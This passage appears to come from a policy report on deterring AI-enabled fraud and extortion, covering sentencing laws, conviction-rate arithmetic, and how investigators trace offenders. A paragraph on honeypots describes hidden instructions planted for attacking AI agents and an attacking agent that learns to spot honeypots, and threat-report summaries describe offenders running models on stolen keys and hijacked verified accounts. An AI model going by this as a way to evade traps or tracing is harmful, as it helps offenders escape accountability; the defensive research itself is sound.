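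The TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force since May 2025, deals with deepfake extortion more directly. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including fabricated images. A threat to publish a fabricated image carries up to 18 months in prison for an image of an adult and up to 30 months for an image of a minor. These sentences are short and apply to conduct that earlier laws covered only in part, so weak evidence that very long sentences deter crime is not a strong argument against them.

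The FBI's count of 2025 extortion complaints that mention AI cannot show whether the Act worked, because it covers months before and after the Act took effect. Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, which could reduce the harm without deterring anyone.

In November 2025, Singapore's parliament passed a law requiring courts to sentence scammers and people who recruit for scam syndicates to between six and 24 strokes of the cane. Courts may also give up to 12 strokes to some people who supply bank accounts or SIM cards. The government presented this as a deterrent. But reported scam cases had already fallen by about a quarter in the first half of 2025, and losses by about an eighth. In July 2025 the police also gained the power to restrict the bank accounts of people they believed were being scammed. A further fall in scams would therefore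 not by itself show that caning works.

An early fall might not last, either. When Britain introduced a legal alcohol limit for drivers in 1967, deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights dropped sharply and then began to climb back. According to Roodman, the researcher H. Laurence Ross thought that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their chance of being caught, and that they gradually learned it was low. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every two million miles driven.

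China has imposed the harshest penalties. In September 2025 a court in Wenzhou sentenced 11 members of the Ming family's criminal group, which had run scam compounds in Myanmar near the Chinese border, to death. China executed them in January 2026. Chinese authorities presented the sentences as a warning to other scam bosses. By then, however, Myanmar had handed over tens of thousands of scam suspects to China, and fighting had driven the big families from their base. Arrests, the loss of the compounds and fear of execution could all have contributed to any decline in scams from that border area. Because the group's crimes also included killing workers, the executions provide little evidence about the effect of penalties for fraud alone.

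### Prolific offenders and accomplices

A long sentence can reduce crime even if it deters nobody, because it keeps the offender in prison, an effect called incapacitation. The Italian pardon also let researchers measure this effect, because it released so many people at once. Buonanno and Raphael estimated from national crime rates that each year a person spent in prison had prevented 14 to 18 crimes, mainly thefts and robberies. The estimate rises to 17 to 21 after adjusting for the fact that some of those released committed fewer crimes because they feared their suspended sentences.

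Incapacitation prevents the most crime when it removes the most active offenders. The National Institute of Justice reports that 2 to 5 percent of offenders commit half or more of all crimes, but that researchers cannot reliably identify them early in their careers. Offending declines steeply at around 35, so a very long sentence covers many years in which the prisoner would have committed little crime anyway. Fraudsters may not follow the same age pattern, since fraud takes less strength and nerve than robbery.

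AI could make incapacitation either more or less useful. One person can now run thousands of conversations, so a single arrest might stop a great deal of fraud. But a fraudster's software, accounts and lists of targets may stay with his partners, and if they can carry on without him, his imprisonment prevents very little.

The threat of a heavy sentence can also persuade an accomplice to give evidence. Suppose a money mule, who moves stolen funds through his bank account, has a 60 percent chance of a five-year sentence if he stays silent, or three years on average. If a prosecutor offers him one year in return for naming his employer, he gains from talking unless he fears retaliation more than two extra years in prison. If the maximum sentence were one year, he could expect only about seven months on average by staying silent, and the prosecutor would have much less to offer. In the United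 States, a judge can go below a mandatory minimum if the prosecutor confirms that the defendant gave substantial help.

The threat of a longer sentence can make an organiser's punishment more certain, because it gives money mules a reason to provide evidence that helps the police identify him. But the police have to catch a mule first, and the mule has to know something useful. The threat can also backfire with trafficked workers in scam compounds, who may avoid the police if they expect to be punished as fraudsters. As AI takes over the conversations with victims, there will be fewer callers to question, so investigators will depend more on the people who supply accounts and move the money.

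## How likely AI-enabled fraudsters are to be caught now

A sentence can only frighten an offender who thinks he might end up in court, and few frauds lead there. The enforcement chain has six steps, but the published statistics fit a shorter version with four:

*P(conviction) = P(reported) × P(identified if reported) × P(arrested if identified) × P(convicted if arrested)*

As an invented example, suppose that victims report 14 percent of frauds, the police identify a suspect in 5 percent of the reported cases and arrest 30 percent of those suspects, and courts convict 70 percent of the people arrested. The chance that a fraud ends in a conviction is then 0.14 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.15 percent (one in 680).

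Now suppose a government can add five percentage points to any one of the four figures.

| Link | Starting value | Chance of conviction after adding five points | Chance of conviction if the link never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 14% | 0.20% | 1.05% |
| Identification | 5% | 0.29% | 2.94% |
| Arrest | 30% | 0.17% | 0.49% |
| Conviction | 70% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Adding five percentage points to the identification rate doubles both that rate and the product, while adding five points to the conviction rate raises them by only a fourteenth. The table leaves out cost, and five points may cost far more at one step than at another. It also assumes that changing one rate doesn't affect the others. If reports doubled and the number of detectives stayed the same, the share of reports that led to a suspect might fall by half, leaving the product unchanged.

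### How many victims report

Britain has fairly good data on reporting. The Office for National Statistics interviews a sample of people in England and Wales about crimes against them, including crimes they told nobody about. It estimated 4.5 million frauds from interviews in the year to June 2026. In the same year Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly, or about 8 for every 100 frauds the survey estimated. This is only a rough guide to the reporting rate, because businesses can use the service but are not in the survey, and because two industry bodies passed on another 1.4 million reports from banks and other firms.

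Many victims have little reason to report fraud. The Office for National Statistics found that, of the frauds that cost the victim money in the year to March 2025, 70 percent cost less than £250 and 70 percent ended with the victim getting everything back. Victims mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in only 13 percent of incidents. In 79 percent, they had no contact with the offender, typically because someone had misused their card or bank details. AI that talks to victims matters mainly in the remaining fifth. Losses there may be larger and victims more willing to report them, so the 8 percent figure may not hold for AI-enabled fraud.

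Victims of deepfake extortion have stronger reasons to stay silent. The offender can threaten to publish the pictures if the victim talks to anyone. Going to the police means showing the image to strangers and may provoke its release, with only a small chance of an arrest, so paying or waiting can look safer. A teenager may also fear his parents' reaction, and someone whose picture is fabricated may doubt that others will believe it is fake. Victims of card fraud at least have to contact the bank to get a refund, but extortion victims lack that incentive because a refund cannot repair a reputation. Companies that pay a ransom have a similar motive to stay silent if they worry about what customers will think. A simpler reporting form will not do much to reduce these fears.

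Unreported fraud also makes total losses hard to estimate. The FBI recorded losses of about $20.8 billion for 2025, but the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true figure at $148.2 billion. The Federation appears to have multiplied all reported losses by about 7.1, which is equivalent to assuming that victims report 14 percent of losses. The ratio is about the same for crimes involving cryptocurrency, with $80.7 billion estimated and $11.4 billion reported, and for AI-enabled fraud, with $6.3 billion estimated and $893 million recorded by the FBI.

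That assumption probably makes the total too high. People are more likely to report large losses than small ones, so the share of money reported should exceed the share of incidents reported. In Britain, the average loss per report to the national service was £10,300 in the year to October 2025, according to the interior ministry's policy paper *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (Home Office, 2026). In the survey, only 11 percent of the frauds that caused a loss cost the victim £1,000 or more. A few huge losses, some of them by businesses, pull up the average, but the gap is still too wide for a flat multiplier to be safe. The Federation also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the total, but the FBI's total already includes complaints that mention AI.

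### From report to sentence in England and Wales

The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* shows what the police did with the reports they had. There are no newer figures, because the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) omits fraud while the police move their records to Report Fraud. The table below compares these outcomes with the survey estimates. Computer misuse, which means hacking and the use of viruses, is the closest category to AI-assisted intrusion.

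| Year to March 2025 | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents against individuals (survey estimate) | 4.2 million | 692,000 |
| Recorded offences | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offences sent to a police force to investigate | 50,715 | 2,202 |
| Offences closed without a suspect | 14,598 | 3,535 |
| Offences that led to a charge or summons | 5,530 | 61 |

Charges amounted to 0.45 percent of recorded frauds and 0.11 percent of recorded computer misuse. Across crimes with a victim, such as theft and assault, the rate was 6.3 percent that year and 7.3 percent the year after.

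Most cases stop before a detective sees them. A national bureau screened the reports and sent police forces only those with a viable lead, about 4 percent. Judging by the outcome codes, the police had a suspect for about 25,700 of the 42,847 frauds they closed during the year, or 60 percent. That is about 2 percent of all recorded frauds, a lower rate than in the invented example. The police brought a charge in 22 percent of the cases with a suspect. In half, the victim supported a prosecution but there wasn't enough evidence, and in another fifth the victim did not want to go on. The police identified suspects less often in hacking cases, closing three quarters of them without one.

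The Home Office counts charges but not arrests. The 5,530 charges equal 0.13 percent of the 4.2 million frauds in the survey. According to the Home Office, about 82 percent of fraud prosecutions over the past five years ended in a conviction, so the chance that a fraud leads to a conviction is roughly 0.11 percent, or one in 900.

The true rate could be higher or lower than this estimate. The charges include frauds against businesses, but the survey does not. British businesses suffer an estimated 6 million frauds a year, and adding those would cut the rate by more than half. On the other hand, some agencies that investigate fraud do not have to report their results to the Home Office, so the estimate may miss some charges. Investigations can also take so long that many of the charges concern frauds from earlier years.

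Charges for fraud rose by 49 percent in the year to March 2025, and the number of cases sent to police forces doubled. Nearly nine tenths of that doubling came from London's Metropolitan Police, which received one very large case, so the increase may not last. But fraud prosecutions have fallen by 56 percent since 2015, and in 2024/25 they were 42 percent below their long-term median, according to *Making the most of police reform* (2026), a briefing by the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption. Courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud in the year to September 2025. A fraud case takes more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 days for the average case.

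One reason fraudsters are unlikely to be caught is that police have few investigators for the number of offences. In an analysis covered in IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026), the law firm Forbes Solicitors calculated that recorded fraud and computer misuse had grown by 88 percent in five years, while the police staff who work on them had grown by 31 percent. Each full-time employee now has an average of 448 recorded offences a year, or about two every working day, up from about 311 a year in 2020. These figures imply a staff of roughly 3,250, which is about 1.4 percent of the total police workforce of 235,753 in March 2025 given in the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales*. Fraud alone makes up 45 percent of the crime that people report in the Crime Survey for England and Wales.

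### American estimates and the missing figures on AI

The best-known American estimate dates from 2018, before generative AI was in common use. In *To Catch a Hacker*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, Eoyang, Peters and colleagues estimated that 0.3 percent of reported cyber incidents, and perhaps 0.05 percent of all incidents, led to an arrest. No agency published a national total of cybercrime arrests, so they assembled one for 2016. State and local police had reported 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service had reported 251 for cybercrime. For the FBI, they assumed a number similar to the 105 and 49 computer intrusion arrests its field offices had made in the two previous years. These figures add up to between 881 and 937, although the paper gives 871 to 927. They divided the total by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's complaint center received in 2016 to get 0.3 percent,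 then divided by six to get 0.05 percent, on the assumption that one victim in six reports the crime.

The estimate divides arrests, most of them for hacking, by complaints about internet crime of every kind. Complaints from an online swindler's victims could therefore be included even if his arrest was not. Only 6,849 state and local agencies had supplied arrest figures, and one arrest can account for many complaints. For these reasons, the estimate understates the share of incidents that lead to an arrest. It may still overstate the share that lead to punishment, since some of the people arrested were never convicted.

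Other definitions produce very different rates. *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap* (Peters and Jordan, 2019) cites a 2013 United Nations survey in which most of the nearly 70 participating states could not supply statistics on cybercrime enforcement. The six that could, mostly in Europe, had about 25 suspects for every 100 recorded offences of illegal access and computer-related fraud or forgery, some 80 times Third Way's figure for reported incidents. Not every suspect is arrested, and the difference between the two rates probably has as much to do with record-keeping as with police work.

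No country appears to publish an arrest rate for AI-enabled fraud. Neither the Home Office's outcome tables nor the offence list that American police use, which the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) reproduces, has a category for it. The American list has codes for wire fraud, impersonation and hacking, and officers can record "cyberspace" as the location of a crime. In 2022 they used the cyberspace code for 32 rapes and 24 aggravated assaults, although the FBI's rules do not allow it for those offences. About a third of law enforcement agencies sent in no data that year. GAO's *Cybercrime*, a report to the US Congress, lists the lack of agreement on what counts as cybercrime among the problems that agencies still have to solve. A code for AI would be harder to apply than the cyberspace code, because officers would have to know how the offender had produced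 a message or a voice.

The British estimate of 0.11 percent is only a rough guide to the rate for AI-enabled fraud. The rate could be higher, because complaints that mention AI involve unusually large losses, which may attract more police attention. It could also be lower if synthetic voices and faces leave investigators with fewer leads.

### Risk per offence and risk per offender

A tiny risk per offence can add up to a large one over a career. If each offence carries a chance *p* of punishment, and the offences are independent of one another, the chance that an offender gets caught at least once in *n* offences is

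*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If the chance of being caught for each offence (*p*) is 0.1 percent, the chance of being caught at least once is 9.5 percent after 100 offences and 63 percent after 1,000. By this measure, fraudsters who commit many offences face a substantial risk of being caught, and AI increases that risk by helping them commit more.

But AI may also lower *p*. Suppose a fraudster uses it to commit 1,000 frauds instead of 100, and the risk per fraud drops from 0.1 to 0.01 percent because the police have no more detectives than before. His career risk is still 9.5 percent, but he has ten times as many victims. If *p* only halves, to 0.05 percent, his career risk rises to 39 percent.

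Investigators can link complaints, and one mistake can expose all of a fraudster's frauds at once, so real offences are not independent. Offenders also face different risks, and a national average can hide a group who face none. Suppose half of them face a risk of 0.2 percent per offence and the other half, who live where no police force will pursue them, face no risk. The average is still 0.1 percent. After 1,000 offences each, the police would have caught 86 percent of the first half and nobody from the second, or 43 percent overall, compared with 63 percent if everyone faced the average risk.

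Even a high career risk may not deter the next offence. A fraudster who has got away with 999 frauds faces a 0.1 percent chance of punishment for the next one, the same as for his first, even though the chance of being punished at some point over 1,000 frauds is 63 percent. Stopping would spare him only that 0.1 percent, because it would not protect him from any investigations still under way into his earlier frauds. His past success may also lead him to underestimate the risk.

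The career risk should matter more to someone who makes one decision about many frauds, such as whether to rent an office and hire callers. AI may make such decisions more common, since an offender can launch a thousand conversations with one command. But he also weighs the proceeds of the whole campaign against the risk. If each of 1,000 frauds brings in $500 and he regards punishment as equivalent to losing $50,000, he stands to gain $500,000 against an expected loss of about $32,000. A much heavier penalty for a long series of frauds would narrow that gap, but at these odds it would have to be equivalent to losing more than $790,000 to make the campaign unprofitable.

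### Why doubling a tiny risk may change nothing

For a single fraud, Becker's model gives the break-even point directly. The fraud pays as long as *p* is below *b/s*, the gain divided by the cost of the punishment. With a gain of $500 and a punishment that costs the offender $50,000, that is

*500 / 50,000 = 1 percent*

At a risk of 0.1 percent, the expected punishment is $50 and the fraudster is $450 ahead on average. If the police double the risk, the expected punishment is $100 and he is still $400 ahead. The risk has to rise tenfold, to 1 percent, before he has a reason to stop. In the invented chain from the start of this section, full reporting by victims would raise the risk to just over 1 percent. Better identification alone could also do this, but the police would have to identify a suspect in 34 percent of reported frauds instead of 5 percent.

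Doubling the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 percent deters offenders whose frauds were only just worth the risk. If punishment costs every offender $50,000, these are the ones whose frauds bring in between $50 and $100. The $35 patio-furniture scam that Squire tested would not be worth the risk even at 0.1 percent, where the expected punishment is $50. But the police are unlikely to open an investigation over $35, so the risk for a scam of that size is probably far below the average.

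All of this assumes that offenders weigh a small chance at its true value. But in prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, people give rare outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. Under the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a 0.1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.84 percent, and a 0.2 percent chance gets about 1.35 percent. Leaving the rest of the theory aside, the $50,000 punishment would then count as $420 at the lower risk and $675 at the higher one. The $500 gain falls between the two, so doubling the risk would stop the fraud after all. These figures are extrapolations, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to gambles with chances of 1 percent or more.

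A beginner who has read about an arrest is probably more likely than an experienced fraudster to overweight a small risk of being caught. People who learn the odds from their own repeated attempts, rather than from a description, tend to give rare events too little weight, because most of them have never experienced one. If each fraud carried a 0.1 percent risk of punishment, 61 percent of offenders would get through their first 500 unpunished. The Home Office assesses that organised groups and individuals see fraud as "low-risk, high-reward", which would be odd if most of them greatly overrated their chance of getting caught.

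## Tracing an AI-assisted crime to a person

Police in England and Wales have a suspect in only about 2 percent of the frauds they record. After an AI-assisted crime, investigators may be able to establish that a voice, picture or message is synthetic, which model made it, or who used the model, but only identifying the user supports an arrest. If a laboratory proves that a ransom video came from a video generator with a million users, the police still have no suspect. To find the user, they mostly look at what else the person needed, such as a bank account, phone number or server.

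### Linking complaints

A detective can rarely spend weeks on one loss of $500. Forty such complaints about the same bank account make a $20,000 case with forty witnesses. Analysts find such cases by searching reports for matching account numbers, telephone numbers, web addresses and false names. Complaints that share these details probably concern one operation.

Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, worked with the South Korean police to automate the first part of this. They trained small language models to find these details in call transcripts, text messages and crime descriptions, and to separate the victim's details from those of the offender and the person he impersonates. Their models beat commercial ones by 0.24 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses details or extracts wrong ones. The test did not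 measure whether the models help police solve more cases.

Whether investigators can link cases depends on how often the offender reuses something, such as a payment account, and on how many victims report. Suppose ten victims pay into the same account and each has a 14 percent chance of reporting. The chance of at least two reports, the minimum for a link, is 42 percent. With 50 victims, it is over 99 percent. If the offender uses a new account for every victim, investigators can't link the cases by account number.

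AI makes wording a weaker clue, but similar wording never proved a common author. In *The Supply Chain and Modus Operandi of Online Romance Fraudsters*, the criminologist David Maimon describes suppliers who provide fraudsters with ready-made love letters and investment pitches. Two gangs may also hire the same money mule, so even a shared account can make unrelated cases look connected.

Police can link more cases to a suspect after an arrest. A Florida man faced eight charges over sexual images made with AI, and police were looking for more victims (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Vero Beach man arrested for using AI*). Detectives then identified five more women, which brought the charges to 88 (Bureau of AI, 2026, *Vero Beach man charged with 88 counts*).

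### Following the money

A victim's payment record shows which account received the money. That account's bank can supply the holder's name and identity documents, the times and internet addresses of logins, and the account the money went to next. Investigators then request the same records from the next bank.

The first name investigators get is usually a money mule's. In the romance frauds that Maimon studied, the people who talk to victims are often not the people who move the money. They spread it across bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and prepaid cards, which makes it harder to trace and freeze. Kim and colleagues note that banks often freeze an account only after the offenders have emptied it. By then the victim has probably lost the money, but the records remain, so a slow investigation can still identify people.

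Cryptocurrency is easier to follow in one way, because anyone can read the ledger of a currency such as Bitcoin. The ledger shows payments between addresses, which are strings of characters with no names attached. Suppose a victim pays address A, and someone later makes one payment that draws on A, B and C. Spending from an address requires its secret key, so the same person probably controls all three. Investigators group addresses this way and follow the coins until some reach an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Many countries require exchanges to verify customers' identities, so the exchange may be able to supply a name.

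The method fails when a service pools many people's coins in one payment, because the addresses in that payment then belong to unrelated people. It also fails when the exchange keeps no proper records, or when the verified customer isn't the offender. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking extortionist who automated opening verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. He also lured people into completing a genuine identity check on a site he controlled, then took over the verified session. An exchange that looked up such an account would find the name of someone he had tricked.

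American courts have accepted evidence from ledger tracing. In 2024 a federal judge in Washington let prosecutors use groupings made by the tracing firm Chainalysis against Roman Sterlingov, over the defence's objection that the firm kept no central record of its false matches. A jury then convicted Sterlingov of running the Bitcoin Fog laundering service.

### Phone numbers, domains and servers

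A telephone company can match a number to a subscriber. If the caller displayed a false number, each company that carried the call has to identify the one it came from. The firm that registered a scam website's domain and the firm that rents out its server may each have the customer's email address, payment card details and the internet addresses the customer logged in from. An internet provider can match an address the customer used at a given minute to a household or business.

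None of these records shows who was at the keyboard, and many do not lead to a suspect. Maimon reports that romance fraudsters use virtual private networks, which replace the user's internet address with another, often one in the country where the fraudster claims to live. Others pay for servers with stolen cards.

But offenders make mistakes. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One French-speaking operator had exposed the address of his server and the credentials of several Telegram bots he ran. Investigators can search the logs of other intrusions for such an address.

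An intrusion that required rare skill used to point to a few capable groups, often working for governments. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. It found lone criminals and a political activist using AI to run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

### A blackmail case in Delhi

According to the police account in Prokerala's *Cyber extortionist arrested for blackmailing women using AI-morphed images* (2026), a stranger sent a 19-year-old woman in Delhi a manipulated picture of her on WhatsApp. He told her to continue the conversation on Snapchat, where he used a false name, and demanded 30,000 rupees (a few hundred dollars) to delete the picture. Her family paid by scanning a QR code.

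Several months later, in February, he demanded more, and she sent another 10,000 rupees through a cyber cafe. He kept asking for money and wanted the contact details of other young women. When she refused, he went on threatening her, and she filed a complaint on India's national cybercrime portal. The police registered a case, and on 4 June 2026 they arrested a 30-year-old man from another part of the city, whom they named.

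Free Press Journal's *Delhi Cyber Police Arrest Man For AI-Based Blackmail Of Young Women* (2026) attributes the man's arrest to digital evidence and reports that the investigation uncovered repeat offences. The complaint gave the police three leads that did not depend on how he had made the picture used for blackmail: the telephone number linked to the WhatsApp account, the Snapchat account's login history, and the account that received money through the QR code.

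The case was also easier than most. The suspect lived in the same city as the victim, so the police needed no help from abroad. He came back for more money, which gave the police a second payment to trace, and his threats eventually drove her to report him. If he had stopped after the first 30,000 rupees, she might never have complained. No court has tested the evidence yet, and the arrest alone does not prove the police have the right man.

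### Records held by AI companies

An offender who uses a hosted model leaves records with the company that runs it. These records can include the offender's email address, payment details, IP addresses, prompts and the model's answers. The company may notice the crime before any victim does.

Anthropic found an app studio in China that used Claude to pose as the members of more than 20 dating apps, which claimed all their members were human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The FBI received only 626 romance-fraud complaints that mentioned AI in all of 2025. Many of the 25,000 may have lost little or nothing, but the comparison suggests that an AI provider can see much that the police cannot.

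Prompts can reveal more about a person than an internet address does. In an espionage case, Anthropic worked out that two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. It did not publish their names.

OpenAI's reports on scams include *Scam operations* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The table shows how close the two companies came to naming anyone.

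| Report | Activity | Whom the company identified | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Scam scripts, impersonation, translation | Networks probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | Banned accounts |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia | A network in Cambodia | Banned accounts |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams | A network probably in or near Poipet, Cambodia | Banned accounts, informed authorities |
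| Anthropic, September 2026 | Deceptive dating apps | An app studio in China | Banned accounts, informed other AI companies, Apple and Google |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Data theft and extortion | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, one by his online aliases | Banned accounts, contacted authorities and victims |

Neither OpenAI's account of the Poipet network nor Anthropic's account of the dating apps names a suspect or mentions an arrest. Police may have made arrests later without saying where the lead came from, so the reports don't show how often the information helps. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* summarises an earlier extortion campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services.

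Google similarly reports the first case in which it believes an offender used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown software flaw. It thinks its discovery of the code may have prevented a large attack. Its measures against people who misuse its Gemini models include disabling their accounts.

Companies can ban an account on much weaker evidence than a criminal court needs. OpenAI's finding that a network "very likely originated in Cambodia" is enough for a ban, but a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person typed the prompts.

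Account records often point to the wrong customer or to none. The dating-app studio bought access through resellers, who rotate many accounts among their clients. Other offenders steal the keys that businesses use to connect their software to a model. Anthropic found a political activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has also seen attackers steal access to paid AI services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an offender may use different models for different parts of the work. Each company then sees only a fragment. If an offender runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company has a record of his prompts.

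A ban is a fairly certain penalty but a very light one. After Anthropic banned a platform that resold access to biology researchers in countries Anthropic does not serve, the operator returned within days. A fraudster who expects to lose only an account will accept the loss and carry on. A ban may also warn him before the police have acted, so its timing matters if they hope to arrest him.

### AI agents that pose as victims

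Tracing usually can't begin until a victim reports the scam. Scambaiters avoid this delay by answering scam messages themselves and pretending to be interested, and AI can now write their replies. They try to get the scammer to say where to send the money, so that a bank can freeze the account or the police can ask who owns it.

Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, analysed five months of such email conversations. The system wrote to 2,638 addresses that had sent scams. Scammers replied in 1,285 cases (49 percent) and gave details of a mule account in 466 (18 percent of all addresses contacted). Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days. Siadati and colleagues reported a success rate of about 32 percent among scammers who replied, though 466 out of 1,285 is 36 percent.

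A person reviewed every message before it went out. For 120 days the reviewers sent the model's text unchanged, and for another 34 days they could edit it. About the same share of scammers disclosed an account in both periods (17.3 percent with editing, 17.8 without), but with editing they did so after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9. The lead author works for Cybera, a company in this field. *Anansi* (2026) describes a similar system for job scams on text message, WhatsApp and Telegram, in which a person steps in when the model's replies start to look artificial.

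Scammers may learn to recognise these agents. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, simulated that contest with a game-theory model, which they based partly on the email study. The simulated scammer starts with a belief *p* that he is talking to a real victim and updates it after each sign *s* in the conversation:

*new p = P(s | victim) × p / [P(s | victim) × p + P(s | agent) × (1 − p)]*

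Suppose a fraudster is 70 percent sure at first that he is talking to a victim, and that agents are three times as likely as victims to press for an account number. His confidence falls to 44 percent after one such request and to 21 percent after a second. If it keeps falling, at some point he does better to leave the conversation.

When agents made up 30 percent of a scammer's contacts in the simulation, they obtained account details in 22.9 percent of their conversations. The rate fell to 2.4 percent when scammers could recognise agents perfectly. It rose to 51.8 percent when the agents became much better at imitating victims and the scammers did not improve.

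Satyam and colleagues conclude that agents gain the advantage when both sides improve at the same pace. But on the path they report, the agents' imitation score is always higher than the scammers' detection score. On scales from 0 to 1, imitation rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75, while detection rises from 0.1 to 0.25 to 0.5. The conclusion might not hold if detection matched imitation.

In the simulation, scamming became unprofitable once agents made up between 55 and 60 percent of contacts. At 58 percent, a scammer would reach about 138 agents for every 100 real people, far more agents than any existing system could supply. Agents collected the most account details when they made up about 45 percent of contacts. The simulated scammers could not replace the mule accounts they lost, whereas real scammers can recruit more mules.

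The agents contribute to certainty of punishment mainly by producing leads without a victim having to report anything. But an account number is only the start of the money trail, and the first person on it will often be a mule. There are also legal limits. Siadati and colleagues cite advice to avoid entrapment, and *Beyond the Prank* (2026) notes that several commentators have questioned the legality of some scambaiters' methods.

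Defenders set similar traps for intruders using honeypots, which are decoy computers that record what an attacker does. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes earlier honeypots that contained hidden instructions for AI agents, so that an attacking agent would reveal itself by following them. Developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions. In another design, defenders plant files that run their code on the attacker's machine, which may help investigators identify the person responsible. AI attackers can also learn to avoid honeypots. One attacking agent recognised 97 percent of open-source honeypots when its prompt included clues to look for, and 19 percent without them.

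### Detecting deepfakes and identifying models

A deepfake detector takes a recording or picture and returns a score for how likely it is to be synthetic. Many detectors do well on material built to test them and much worse on material from the internet. Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on video, audio and images that people had shared online in 2024. The best commercial video detector was correct about 78 percent of the time. Fakes and detectors have changed since then, so the figure is more useful as a warning about laboratory results than as a measure of today's tools.

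Suppose the police check 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that correctly identifies 78 percent of fake clips and 78 percent of real ones. It flags 78 of the fakes and 198 of the real clips, so 72 percent of its flags are wrong. If half the clips were fake, only 22 percent of the flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore stronger evidence when investigators already have other reasons to suspect a fake.

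Victims of voice-cloning fraud rarely record the call, so there is often nothing to test. In other cases, testing is unnecessary. A woman whose picture an extortionist has altered knows that it is fake, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies whether the picture is real or fake. Proof that content is synthetic matters most when the law makes the use of AI part of the offence, as the proposed AI Fraud Deterrence Act would, or when a defendant claims that a genuine recording of him is a deepfake.

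Model identification compares a text, an image or a log of an attack with patterns typical of known models. It mainly helps investigators work out which company might have the offender's records. It becomes less reliable when someone edits the output, or when developers train one model on another's answers, which makes the two more alike. Even a correct match can lead investigators to the wrong company. Anthropic reports that some AI developers in China secretly passed their users' requests to Claude. An offender among those users would have produced text in Claude's style without having an account with Anthropic. Watermarks could make identification easier where the developer has added them.

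In American federal courts, a party that offers a recording must first produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from someone who was present can be enough. An expert who relies on a detector must also persuade the judge that the method is reliable and properly applied. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges consider whether others have tested and reviewed the method, its known error rate, the standards for its use and how widely experts accept it. A detector's error rate on clean studio recordings is weak evidence of its accuracy on a compressed clip from a messaging app, so its score is better suited to guiding an investigation than to proving a case.

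Police may be able to identify an offender without establishing whether the content is fake, as a Pennsylvania case shows. In 2021 a prosecutor in Bucks County accused a woman of making a deepfake video of a girl in her daughter's cheerleading programme. Outside experts doubted that the video was fake, and the prosecution dropped the claim. But the police had traced anonymous messages to her through telephone and internet records, and a jury convicted her of harassment over those messages in 2022.

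### Accusing the wrong person

Records that lead to an offender can also lead to someone the offender has used. A stolen key leads to the business that owns it, a hijacked exchange account to the person who passed the identity check, and a bank account to a mule. Satyam and colleagues note that scammers recruit some mules through job offers or romance scams, and these people may not know what they are doing. OpenAI found signs that some people in the Poipet network were victims of trafficking. In that network, police could correctly identify who typed the messages and still arrest someone who had been forced to type them.

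A clerical error can lead police to the wrong suspect. In 2011 English police arrested Nigel Lang on suspicion of possessing indecent images of children, because an extra keystroke in an internet address had led them to the wrong household. He was innocent, and the police later paid him £60,000 in compensation. The case did not involve AI, but investigators use the same kind of record to trace AI-assisted crimes. Software that links thousands of complaints could repeat a single wrong entry in every case it links.

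Wrongful punishment can also weaken deterrence. In Becker's model, a person compares the risk of punishment if he offends with the risk if he does not. If *e* is the chance that he is punished although innocent, the crime pays when

*b > (p − e) × s*

For most people *e* is too close to zero to matter. It matters more for someone who already has a record or shares an address with a suspect, since police may pursue him whatever he does. Deterrence probably suffers more because the real offender stays free while detectives investigate someone else, and learns that he can shift the blame.

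Investigators can reduce the risk of arresting the wrong person by waiting until independent records identify the same suspect. If a bank account, a phone and a login history all lead to one person, a single stolen identity is a less likely explanation. But these records are not always independent. A thief who has taken over someone's email may be able to use it to open a bank account and a phone line in the victim's name, and all three would then point to the victim.

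## Provenance and identity requirements

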